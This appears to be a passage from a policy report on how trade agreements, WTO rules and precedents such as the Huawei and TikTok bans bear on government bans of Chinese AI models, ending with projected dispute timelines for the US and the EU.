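China applied to join the CPTPP in September 2021, and Taiwan applied less than a week later, which makes both applications politically awkward. Members decide by consensus, and by late 2025 they had not opened accession talks with China. DEPA's members set up a working group on China's application in August 2022, but China had not joined DEPA by late 2025.

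Joining the CPTPP would let China challenge a Japanese or Australian ban under much clearer rules. It would also expose China's own blocking of foreign AI services to challenge. Either side could defend its restrictions by invoking the broad security clause, so China's membership might produce more complaints without opening many markets.

USMCA also gives Canada and Mexico a reason to be careful about admitting China to the CPTPP. If a USMCA member enters a free trade agreement with a "non-market country", the other members may end USMCA on six months' notice and replace it with an agreement between themselves. The United States treats China as a non-market economy, and could argue that this clause would apply to Canada and Mexico if China joined the CPTPP.

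### The 2026 review of USMCA

USMCA required its members to review the agreement in July 2026. On 1 July the United States declined to extend it in its current form, so its members will review it yearly until 2036. The agreement remains in force, and ICPA had found no change to the digital trade chapter by 18 October.

US public complaints about digital trade have little to do with AI models. In *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees*, US Trade Representative Greer (2025) criticizes Canada's laws on streaming and online news. Greer also reports that an industry group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, wants an AI annex added if governments reopen the chapter. The annex would create a forum for the three countries and a place for new commitments. Public Citizen instead asked for the removal of rules that could stop governments from restricting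 data flows or requiring local servers.

Another American demand could matter more for bans. Greer wants closer alignment with Canada and Mexico on tariffs, export controls and investment screening. Mexico's July 2026 update brought its export controls closer to American ones, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Economic Security*. Export controls restrict what leaves a country, so the update doesn't stop Mexicans from using Chinese models.

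Canada suspended talks with the United States in August and imposed counter-tariffs in September, and the United States responded by banning imports of some Canadian goods. Mexico expected another round of talks with the United States before the end of the year. The US government is collecting public comments for the 2027 review until 12 January.

Some supporters of the chapter want a stronger version. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that ordinary free trade rules for online transactions are no longer enough and that new rules should reflect the partners' geopolitical interests. Such rules might protect Canadian models from American bans and make it easier for all three countries to exclude Chinese ones.

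### The Agreement on Electronic Commerce

The Agreement on Electronic Commerce includes both China and the European Union, but it gives governments little basis for challenging a ban. Its rules cover topics including electronic signatures and contracts, spam, consumer protection and customs duties on electronic transmissions. ITIF calls it a much weaker version of USMCA's digital chapter, because it neither bans data localization nor guarantees free data flows. It also lacks rules on source code and equal treatment for digital products.

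The gaps result partly from American policy. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for proposals on data flows, local servers and source code, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home. In July 2024 the remaining negotiators settled on a narrower text that carried over the WTO's security exceptions. The United States said the text fell short and named the security exception as one of the problems.

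Participants wanted to add the agreement to the WTO's rules but didn't get the required consensus of all members. At the Yaoundé conference in March 2026, they adopted an interim arrangement to apply the agreement among themselves. The WTO's director-general agreed to act as depositary, the official who receives countries' ratifications. The arrangement also provides for a committee and for help from WTO staff, including in disputes.

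India and Pakistan questioned whether a group of members could use the WTO's institutions in this way without every member's consent, and the United States and Brazil joined them in July. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) quotes the American position that the deal "is not a WTO agreement". Pakistan did not object to the deal's substance. Okonjo-Iweala replied that her role complied with international law and that WTO rules didn't forbid it.

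The participants answered India's questions in writing in September. At the October meeting of all members, the United States maintained that the director-general had no authority to act as depositary, and the EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

The outcome will affect who administers the agreement and how participants settle disputes under it, but it will make little difference to AI bans. Even if every WTO member accepted the agreement, Germany could block a Chinese chatbot without breaking any commitment in it about access, data flows or equal treatment.

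### American deals that ask partners to match US restrictions

Since 2025 the United States has also signed "reciprocal" trade agreements, in which partners accept American demands in return for limits on new US tariffs. Some of these agreements, such as the one signed with Malaysia on 26 October 2025, could help a ban spread to other countries. The United States signed similar agreements with Cambodia the same day and with Indonesia in February 2026.

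Article 5.1 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) applies when the United States restricts imports of "a good or service of a third country" and considers the restriction relevant to its economic or national security. The United States intends to notify Malaysia of such restrictions. Malaysia must then adopt or maintain a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect", or agree on a timetable that both governments accept, to address "a shared economic or national security concern".

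The clause could apply to some model bans, most clearly the hosted-service ban, which prohibits a service from another country. It could also apply to a weights ban, at least where the ban stops people from downloading a model from abroad. It probably doesn't apply to the federal order on DeepSeek, which governs what agencies may buy and use but doesn't restrict imports into the American market.

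Malaysian politicians disagree about how much the clause requires. The trade ministry, MITI, said that it doesn't force Malaysia to follow American sanctions and that the two governments must first talk. In The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*, Zafrul, who defended the pact for the government, argues that Malaysia only has to act on problems both countries share. Azmin Ali, a former trade minister now in opposition, calls Article 5.1 the "most damaging clause" and thinks it would force Malaysia to side with Washington.

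The text supports Azmin Ali more than the ministry's answer suggests. Malaysia "shall" act after a notification, and the only alternative the article names is an agreed timetable. But the word "shared" gives Malaysia a reasonable basis for refusing. If it saw no danger in students using DeepSeek, it could say that only the United States had the concern.

Matching an American ban could also breach Malaysia's WTO duties, which the pact expressly recognizes. If Malaysia blocked DeepSeek but not similar French and American services, China could bring an MFN claim. Malaysia would then need its own defence, but it has normal relations with China, and a promise to Washington isn't among the circumstances listed in the WTO's security exception. China could also consider a claim under RCEP.

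Another clause, Article 5.2, could restrict more than American law does. It commits Malaysia to cooperate with the United States "with a view to restricting transactions" between Malaysians and companies on the US Entity List. That list is an export control, so an American bank can generally still pay to use the models of Zhipu, which is on it. The same payment by a Malaysian bank would be a transaction with a listed company, and Article 5.2 could lead Malaysia to block it, although the article only requires Malaysia to cooperate, and within Malaysian law.

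Malaysia must also consult Washington before it signs a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If Malaysia signs a free trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardizes those interests, and talks fail, the United States may end its own pact with Malaysia and bring back its higher tariffs. The pact's data commitment covers transfers "across trusted borders", a phrase that could exclude China.

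These clauses have little force for now, because the pact takes effect only after both countries confirm that they have completed their legal procedures. In July 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). Five opposition members had already challenged the pact in court, and the government had asked the court to strike out their suit (The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026)).

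Washington would enforce the pact mainly through tariffs. The pact has no panel of adjudicators, so a government that thinks the other has broken it can act under its own law, after consultations where practicable. The pact also lets the United States add tariffs for reasons such as security or unfair trade.

Malaysia is now facing the effects of that freedom. Johari says the United States agreed to cap its tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 per cent. But an existing 10 per cent duty over forced labour and a possible 18 per cent duty over excess production capacity would total 28 per cent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). Talks will continue into the first quarter of 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026).

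Malaysia could copy an American ban to avoid higher tariffs, even before it ratifies the pact. But if Washington raises the tariffs anyway, Malaysia will have less reason to give up cheap Chinese models in return for the 19 per cent tariff ceiling.

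## What happened when governments banned telecom equipment and apps

None of the best-known bans on Chinese telecom equipment and apps has reached a WTO panel. China has objected to several of them in WTO councils by raising specific trade concerns, complaints that don't start a legal dispute. Governments that changed course did so because of domestic court rulings, cost or diplomacy.

### Australia's 5G decision

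In August 2018 Australia became the first country to bar China's two big makers of network equipment, Huawei and ZTE, from its 5G mobile networks. In its guidance, the government warned operators about suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". The guidance named no company or country, but Huawei announced that the government had barred it and ZTE from supplying 5G equipment.

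The Australian government also gave a technical reason. In older networks, an operator could let a distrusted company supply the antennas but keep it out of the core, where the most sensitive functions were. The government argued that 5G moves some of those functions towards the edge of the network, so keeping a supplier out of the core no longer gives enough protection.

China told the WTO's goods council in 2019 that Australia's decision was discriminatory. Australia answered that it had assessed risks and had not singled out any country. The decision still stands. China brought a WTO case against Australia in 2021, but it was about duties on railway wheels, wind towers and stainless steel sinks.

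Australia's neutral wording would have helped it before a panel, and similar wording would help a government that banned AI services based on their risk instead of their country of origin. Australia also had no large 5G manufacturer of its own to protect. The ban mainly benefited Finland's Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson, so China's natural claim was under MFN. A country without a major AI developer would be in a similar position if it banned a Chinese model and its companies switched to American ones.

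### American purchasing and licensing bans

The US Congress used its defence budget law of August 2018 to restrict federal purchases from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Under Section 889 of the law, agencies have been barred from buying the restricted equipment since August 2019. Since August 2020, they also generally may not sign contracts with companies that use it as an important part of their own systems. A company that sells boots to the army may therefore have to replace a Huawei router in its office, even if it doesn't use the router for its army contract.

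Congress feared that Beijing could use the equipment to spy on Americans or disrupt their networks. Huawei denied being a security risk and sued in Texas, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2020, finding that Congress could decide how agencies and contractors spend federal money.

The first part of section 889 fits the WTO's exemptions for government purchasing quite well. The second part is easier to challenge because it also restricts what private companies use in work unrelated to the government. If Congress wrote a similar rule for AI, a contractor might have to stop using a Chinese model in its accounting department.

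The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, later imposed restrictions that went beyond government purchasing. Most devices that send radio signals need its authorization before anyone can import or sell them. In November 2022 it stopped authorizing new Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, which kept new products out of the whole American market. Equipment it had already authorized stayed legal.

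That order is more open to a trade-law challenge than a purchasing ban. China could argue under GATT that refusing all authorizations to named Chinese companies works like an import ban and treats their products worse than similar American ones. The United States would defend the order on security grounds. China has complained in the goods council about American restrictions on communications products, but it has not brought a case over them. WTO's *Services bodies discuss digital payments, LDC participation and trade trends* (2026) lists American telecom measures among the concerns the services council reviewed at its meetings of 30 November to 4 December.

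American courts have imposed some limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court largely upheld the FCC's restrictions on two Chinese makers of security cameras, Hikvision and Dahua, but found the agency's definition of "critical infrastructure" too broad. Congress would face the same drafting problem if it barred Chinese AI models from critical infrastructure, as the House committees propose.

Removing equipment already in use took much longer than banning new purchases. In 2020 Congress set up a $1.9 billion programme to pay small carriers, many of them rural, to replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment. The FCC approved claims of about $4.98 billion, and Congress supplied the missing $3.08 billion only in December 2024. Some carriers had to leave the equipment running while they waited for the money.

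### Britain, Germany and Sweden

Britain first tried inspection. From 2010, a centre near Oxford examined Huawei's products and source code. Huawei paid for the centre, and British officials helped oversee it. By 2019 its oversight board could give only limited assurance that Huawei's equipment was safe. The inspectors kept finding poor engineering and struggled to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

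In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and cap its share of the rest at 35 per cent. It abandoned that compromise in July, after new American export controls threatened Huawei's chip supply. Officials said they could no longer be confident in equipment built with replacement parts and ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027. Germany chose a slower and narrower approach. In 2024 it agreed with its operators that they would take Chinese components out of their 5G cores by the end of 2026 and replace key Chinese management software in the rest of the network by the end of 2029.

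Sweden's telecom regulator, PTS, banned Huawei's 5G equipment in 2020 on the advice of the country's security service, making the ban a condition of an auction of 5G frequencies. Operators that won frequencies could not install new Huawei or ZTE equipment in the central functions of the networks using them, and had until 1 January 2025 to remove what they already had. An appeals court later upheld the ban, as TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network* reports.

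China could more easily accuse Sweden than Australia of protectionism, since the Swedish company Ericsson is one of Huawei's main competitors. But Ericsson's chief executive publicly opposed the ban, because the company had a large business in China. Ericsson reported a sharp fall in its Chinese sales in 2021.

### Huawei's claim against Sweden

Huawei could bring its own case against Sweden under a 1982 investment treaty between China and Sweden, an option the WTO doesn't offer to companies. The treaty protects investors from each country in the other, and Huawei used it to start arbitration in January 2022, according to International Arbitration Database's *Huawei v Sweden*. The case is before three arbitrators at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. In a statement in TechObserver's *Chinese IT major Huawei drags Sweden to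 court over 5G ban* (2022), Huawei argues that the decision to exclude it "significantly harmed" its investment and broke Sweden's international obligations. Press reports put its initial claim at about 5.2 billion kronor, worth around $550 million at the time.

Sweden asked the arbitrators to consider its objections in a separate first phase, which might have ended the case early. The arbitrators refused because the objections were too closely connected with the main dispute, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023). The European Commission also asked to make a submission. Sweden supported the request and Huawei opposed it, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6*.

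The hearing took place in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) covered the next steps. No award has become public.

If Huawei wins, Sweden might have to pay damages for past losses, which a WTO ruling never requires. That could make other governments more careful about banning companies that have invested in their countries. A Huawei win would help DeepSeek much less, because Huawei had offices, staff and contracts in Sweden, whereas DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that it had not entered the Italian market. A company that only publishes weights online, or answers questions from servers in China, would struggle to show that it has an investment abroad. The United States and China also have no bilateral investment treaty, so a Chinese AI company could not bring a claim like Huawei's against the United States.

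### What European judges have said

An Estonian case before the EU's highest court could settle how far member states may go in banning equipment. In 2022 Elisa Eesti, a telecom operator, asked for permission to use Huawei hardware and software in its networks. The Estonian authorities considered Huawei a high-risk supplier and the equipment a threat to national security. Elisa Eesti challenged the decision, and a court in Tallinn referred questions to the EU court.

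On 19 March 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the EU, proposed that states may in principle exclude equipment because of who makes it. According to the court's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), she would let a government assess foreign manufacturers differently from European ones, but not act on "a general suspicion". The government would have to examine how the operator would use the equipment and what risks that use creates, and a national court would have to be able to check that the decision is proportionate.

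Her opinion doesn't bind the judges. In *Caveats to national security block on telecoms components, says CJEU Advocate General*, Pinsent Masons expected a judgment later in 2026, but none had appeared by early December.

If the court agrees with her, a European government could face a stricter test at home than under the WTO's security exception, because a European court would also ask whether the ban went too far. Officials banning an AI model might have to distinguish between a hospital that lets it suggest diagnoses and a hotel that uses it to translate menus.

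In a second opinion in September 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi argued that EU states may exclude companies from public tenders on national security grounds but must respect EU law, including proportionality, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. On that view, a government agency could ban an AI model, though a supplier with rights under EU law could still ask a court to review the ban.

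European judges have disagreed about who pays when a government bans equipment. Advocate General Ćapeta thought that Estonia's restriction limited Elisa Eesti's use of its property but didn't take it away, so the company would not normally be owed compensation. Estonia had let the company keep Huawei equipment in its 5G network until the end of 2025 and in older networks until the end of 2029, according to Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026).

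Three months later a Danish court ordered the state to pay 80 million kroner (about $12 million) to TDC NET, which had to strip Huawei equipment from its fibre network. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*, reports that the company had asked for 195 million kroner. The court applied the Danish constitution and stressed that TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011, had to replace all of it, and was the specific target of the removal order.

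The Danish reasoning could help a software company that built its main product on a Chinese model if the government later ordered that company by name to remove the model. A law that applied to every user would look more like ordinary regulation. In either case, any compensation would go to the local user, not to the Chinese developer.

### China's objections to the EU's Cybersecurity Act

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace these differing national limits. Its revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would cover 18 critical sectors, including energy and transport, and require the removal of high-risk suppliers from mobile networks.

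The Commission would first designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* explains that the criteria are mainly non-technical, such as laws on reporting software flaws in advance, a lack of legal remedies, or hacking that the state supports or tolerates. Companies with links to a designated country would then generally become high-risk suppliers. They could ask for an exemption if they had clear evidence that they were effectively addressing the risks, though CMS expects few to meet that standard. The consequences range from data transfer restrictions and staff vetting to full market bans, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*.

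China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, sent formal comments to the Commission on 17 April. It argued that the proposal could breach MFN and national treatment obligations, as well as the WTO agreements on goods, services, subsidies and technical barriers. It asked the EU to remove the provisions on countries of concern and non-technical risks, and threatened countermeasures if the EU went ahead and discriminated against Chinese companies.

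China repeated its objections in the goods council in May and in the services council in June. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, lists the EU services commitments on which it relied:

- advice on installing computer hardware
- software implementation
- data processing
- database services
- computer maintenance and repair

China acknowledged that a few member states, including Malta and Poland, had kept reservations. It argued that in the other member states, the proposal would stop Chinese companies from supplying services that the EU had promised to admit. It also cited the GATS rule that members must administer general measures affecting services in a "reasonable, objective and impartial manner".

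The EU's public case is based on the idea that a technically sound product can still be a risk if its supplier answers to a hostile government. TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers* quotes the Commission's explanation of the proposal, which refers to "strategic risks of undue foreign interference and critical dependencies" and calls the measures targeted and proportionate. China told the May meeting that the EU had not sufficiently justified invoking the security exception. The EU reply reported in *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng, 2026) addresses only a second bill, on industrial subsidies, which the EU said was still open to revision.

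Van den Bossche (2026), in *Preliminary Thoughts on the European Commission Proposal for the Cybersecurity Act 2.0*, largely agrees with China. He expects that a complainant could quite easily show that the EU would treat Chinese goods and services worse than similar ones, although a claim under the agreement on technical barriers to trade would be harder. He doubts that the EU could prove that such broad exclusions are necessary, and argues that political or economic differences don't amount to an emergency. He adds that a dispute between the EU and China would end in a binding ruling because both belong to an interim appeal arrangement.

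Van den Bossche is a former chair of the WTO's Appellate Body, so his reading carries weight. But he also teaches at a Chinese university and advises the law firm King & Wood. The EU has better arguments than his summary suggests. It could say that its criteria apply to every country and that a supplier can earn an exemption. It could also try to argue that Russia's war in Ukraine and China's support for Russian industry amount to an emergency, but it would still have to explain what the war has to do with, for example, a Chinese company that maintains hospital computers.

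Cost may change the proposal before any legal challenge does. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official* (Huang, 2026) reports that the research arm of GSMA, the mobile operators' association, put the cost of removing Chinese equipment at up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's figure. Digi.no's *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa* cites a trade journalist's warning that GSMA gets much of its funding from Huawei, which says it had no role in the estimate. Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026) reports that telecom executives have also resisted the plan. In early December the services council was still discussing the proposal as a measure under consideration.

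The proposal could matter more for AI than any of the earlier telecom bans. According to Kanth, China objects to a rule that would restrict "remote data processing" from a designated country. That phrase almost literally describes what happens when a European power company sends a question to DeepSeek's servers. If the EU adopted the rule and designated China, a dispute over it could be the first real test of a partial ban on hosted AI services, even if the case began with solar inverters or mobile networks.

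### India's app bans

In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought at the countries' disputed Himalayan border, and 20 Indian soldiers died. Two weeks later India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat. According to Bermingham's *TikTok, WeChat bans by US and India broke WTO rules, China says*, India alleged that the apps secretly sent users' data to servers outside the country. The order also cited India's sovereignty, defence and public order. App stores removed the apps and internet providers blocked them.

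India banned more than 200 Chinese apps by the end of 2020 and made the first 59 bans permanent in January 2021. TikTok lost its largest market outside China by number of users. China's embassy in New Delhi called the first order discriminatory and accused India of abusing the security exception. China then took its objections to the services council, which still listed India's measures on mobile apps as a trade concern in December 2026.

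India would have had a good security defence in 2020 because soldiers had just died in a clash between two armies. That is far closer to the WTO panels' idea of an emergency than a surplus of steel is. India would still have had to explain why its security required banning photo editors as well as apps that track users' locations.

India's defence has weakened since it and China agreed on border patrols in October 2024 and resumed direct flights a year later. The panel rulings don't settle whether a government may keep a measure for years after the emergency behind it has eased. China could argue that an exception for action "taken in time of war or other emergency" shouldn't excuse a permanent ban. India could answer that it acted during the emergency, which is all the words require, and that the border dispute is unresolved.

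Banned products also returned in India. In July 2020 the government had to ban 47 more apps, many of which were "lite" versions or clones of those on the first list. For two other banned products, a new operator mattered more than the product's origin. India banned the mobile game PUBG in September 2020 because the Chinese company Tencent published it there. The game's South Korean owner took over publishing and released an Indian version under a new name in 2021, which India blocked in 2022 and allowed again in 2023. The fashion app Shein returned in 2025 under a licence to an Indian company, Reliance.

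### TikTok and WeChat in the United States

In August 2020 President Trump issued orders against TikTok and WeChat under a law giving presidents emergency economic powers. The administration claimed that data collected by the apps could help Beijing track federal employees and "build dossiers of personal information for blackmail" (quoted in Bermingham). The Commerce Department planned to remove both apps from American app stores on 20 September, then stop companies from providing the technical services the apps needed. A separate order told ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell its American business.

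American judges stopped the app bans. In California, a judge blocked the WeChat order on free speech grounds because many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for the app. Judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the TikTok restrictions on the narrower ground that the emergency powers law doesn't let a president restrict personal communications or the exchange of "informational materials", such as films, photographs and artworks. President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021.

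China raised the orders in the services council on 2 October 2020, together with India's bans. It claimed that the American orders breached US services commitments, and argued that they were more burdensome than necessary and lacked objective and transparent criteria. It also complained that the United States had not notified the council of the orders. The United States replied that it had reviewed the apps thoroughly and found specific security risks. According to *App Bans and International Trade Obligations*, a post on a trade law blog, the United States did not invoke the WTO's security exception at the meeting.

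China did not go on to file a case. Trade experts had warned that if it did, the country it sued would probably sue back over China's own blocking of foreign apps and websites, Bermingham reports. Facebook, YouTube and Google's search engine have been unavailable in mainland China for more than a decade. The United States had done some of the groundwork for such a case in 2011, when it used a GATS transparency rule to ask China which websites it blocked and why. China gave general answers about its laws, and the United States never brought a case either.

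In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law that was not subject to the limits on the president's emergency powers. It gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies could face fines of $5,000 for every user they helped to reach the app. The law also let the president apply the same rule to other large apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

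The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law on 17 January 2025 without dissent. It accepted that China could use TikTok to collect data on 170 million American users, and held that this concern justified the law even if it burdened free speech. It didn't rely on the government's other argument, that Beijing might manipulate what users saw. WTO rules played no part in the ruling. An American statute prevents companies from challenging federal laws for breaching WTO agreements.

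TikTok shut down in the United States on the evening of 18 January and returned the next day, after Trump promised to delay enforcing the law. He then postponed enforcement several times. In January 2026 TikTok's American operations moved to a joint venture in which the software company Oracle and the investors Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15 per cent. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent.

A forced sale creates a different trade problem from a block. China could have argued that the 2024 law capped ByteDance's stake, in breach of the market access rule on foreign shareholdings. But China, which had to approve the export of TikTok's recommendation technology, allowed the deal to go ahead. It would gain little from challenging the law now that it has accepted the deal.

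### What carries over to AI

The absence of a ruling doesn't mean these bans were lawful, or that China accepted them. China has raised its concerns year after year, which makes it hard to argue that WTO members tacitly agreed to allow such measures. It has also put arguments on record that other members could cite if they challenged China's own restrictions on AI.

The practical comparison is less favourable to governments that want to ban weights.

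| | Telecom equipment | Phone app | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding it | Operators can list what they installed. | Most downloads come through two app stores. | Copies can sit on any computer under any name. |
| Supplier's continuing power | It often provides repairs and updates. | It runs the service and can change it. | It has none over existing copies. |
| Removing it | Operators replace hardware. | Stores delist it and networks block its servers. | Users delete files and test a replacement. |
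| Making a copy | This takes a factory. | A copy lacks the original's users and content. | A copy works as well as the original. |

Australia worried that a foreign government could give orders to a supplier that was still involved in the network. That concern applies to a hosted AI service, whose operator in China can read questions and alter answers every day. It applies less well to downloaded weights, because a government banning them would need evidence about the model itself. Britain's experience with Huawei suggests that such evidence is hard to get even with the source code and a permanent team of inspectors. Inspectors can at least confirm that two weight files are identical, but they can't read the weights as they would read a program.

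Delisting worked against TikTok in India partly because a social network depends on its users, and someone who copied the app's code would not have had them. A copied language model works without other users, so each of India's problems with clones would be worse with a model ban, and officials would have to prove where each renamed file came from.

The TikTok law as written would not cover foreign AI models. It applies to apps that let users see other users' content, which chatbots usually don't offer, and a file of weights is not an app. Congress would need to pass a new law to ban them. Users would probably challenge that law on free speech grounds, and the Supreme Court's reasoning about data collection wouldn't help the government much in defending a ban on locally run weights.

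Paying to replace banned equipment was harder than finding it, since a rural carrier knew which masts had Huawei radios. The reverse may be true of AI models. A company that uses a Chinese model through an American cloud service might switch to another model in an afternoon, then spend weeks checking that its product still works. Finding every product that contains the Chinese model could take far longer, and the Danish ruling suggests that some users might ask the government to pay.

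The TikTok settlement could also hurt the United States in a dispute over a ban on derivative products. Under the settlement, the joint venture retrains TikTok's recommendation algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle secures it in an American cloud. China could ask why Washington accepts a Chinese-made algorithm that Americans have retrained and control, but not a coding tool that an American company has built by retraining a Chinese model.

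## What a complaint could achieve

If the United States blocked DeepSeek's servers this winter and China filed a WTO complaint in January 2027, China could win a ruling by the end of 2028, but the ban could stay in force. If the EU had imposed the same ban, China could eventually get a binding ruling.

### A complaint against the United States

A WTO complaint could realistically take about 22 months to produce a panel ruling, as China's most recent win against the United States did. That case concerned the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate law that gave extra tax credits to renewable energy projects built with American materials. According to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), China complained in March 2024, WTO members set up a panel in September, and the panel ruled in January 2026.

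At that pace, the talks on DeepSeek would fail by about March 2027. The United States could then block China's first request for a panel, as it blocked Brazil's on 24 November 2026 in a dispute over import duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). It couldn't block a second request, so the panel would start in about July 2027 and rule in about November 2028.

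The United States would invoke the security exception and might offer little other defense. In the tax credit case, it used the exception to defend a rule that denied a credit to buyers of electric cars whose batteries had parts made by companies under Chinese jurisdiction. USTR argued that invoking the exception "ends the WTO's review". The panel never ruled on that argument, because Congress ended the car credit and China dropped that part of its case.

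A panel that followed earlier rulings would reject the American argument and probably find no emergency. If China won, members would normally adopt the panel's report within 60 days. But the United States could appeal first, as it did less than four weeks after losing the tax credit case. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020) explains that members do not adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and this appeal would stay pending indefinitely.

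The Appellate Body is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each case. Governments appoint them by consensus, so a single government can stop an appointment. The United States has blocked every appointment since 2017. Two of the last three members finished their terms in December 2019, and the third left in 2020. In November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again. It says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

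At the end of 2028, China would therefore have a public report by independent adjudicators finding that the ban broke American promises. It could quote the report in negotiations and in later cases. But the United States would have no deadline to comply, and China would have no permission to retaliate. In the tax credit case, the panel recommended that the United States withdraw the credits by 1 October 2026, as ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* reported. The appeal left that date without legal force.

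Governments have appealed more than 30 panel rulings into the void. Developing countries filed over half of these appeals, according to Naidu, who counts China as a developing country. China could hardly call the tactic illegitimate, since it filed such an appeal itself in 2023, after a panel ruled against China's duties responding to American steel tariffs.

WTO members are discussing ways to make panel reports final, but Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026) finds that no official WTO negotiation has made real progress for at least two years.

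### The same complaint against the European Union

China and the EU both belong to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which some WTO members set up in 2020 to handle appeals while the WTO's Appellate Body can't function. It relies on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets two governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. MPIA members promise to use arbitration for appeals during this period and not to appeal to the Appellate Body.

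After a panel starts work on a dispute between two MPIA members, the two sides file an agreement that applies the arrangement to their case. The panel shows both sides its final report before publishing it. A side that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work, then takes the report to three arbitrators chosen at random from a pool of ten. The arbitrators aim to decide within 90 days, and their award binds both sides without a vote by WTO members. If neither side appeals, WTO members adopt the panel's report in the usual way.

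| Approximate date | Ban by the United States | Ban by the EU |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | China asks for talks | China asks for talks |
| July 2027 | Members set up a panel | Members set up a panel |
| November 2028 | The panel rules for China | The panel rules for China |
| December 2028 | The United States appeals into the void | The EU appeals to arbitrators |
| March 2029 | No further step | The arbitrators issue a binding award |
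| Mid-2030 | No further step | The EU's time to comply runs out |

These dates assume that China wins at every stage. The EU might defend its ban successfully on privacy grounds, and a complicated case could take longer.

Cambodia joined the MPIA in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members that account for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). A joint statement from March, MPIA participants' *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), lists all the other members.

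| Region | MPIA members |
|---|---|
| Europe | The EU and its 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Cambodia, China, Hong Kong, Japan, Macao, Malaysia, New Zealand, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, Viet Nam |
| Americas | Barbados, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay |
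| Africa | Benin |

The United States, India, South Korea and Taiwan are not members of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). If any of them banned a Chinese model and lost a WTO case over the ban, it could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the appeal. China could do the same if the United States won a case over China's blocking of American AI services.

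Arbitrators have issued two awards under the MPIA. The EU mostly won the first, in December 2022, over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Colombia took until November 2025 to adopt a resolution that it said removed the remaining faults, so a binding award doesn't guarantee quick compliance. In the second, in July 2025, the EU won much of its case against China, whose courts had stopped patent owners from suing in other countries.

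### What the winner can do

The EU could comply without fully lifting its ban, for example by letting DeepSeek back in on condition that an independent European company controls users' data. If it didn't comply or agree on compensation, China could ask for permission to retaliate.

A complainant should first retaliate in the same sector, so China might restrict European computer companies. If that wouldn't be practical or effective, it could restrict other services or raise duties on European goods. Arbitrators can check that the retaliation matches the harm. If the ban cost DeepSeek €40 million a year in European sales, China could withdraw benefits worth about €40 million a year. That is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of euros in goods that China and the EU trade, although China could concentrate the duties on a politically sensitive product such as French brandy.

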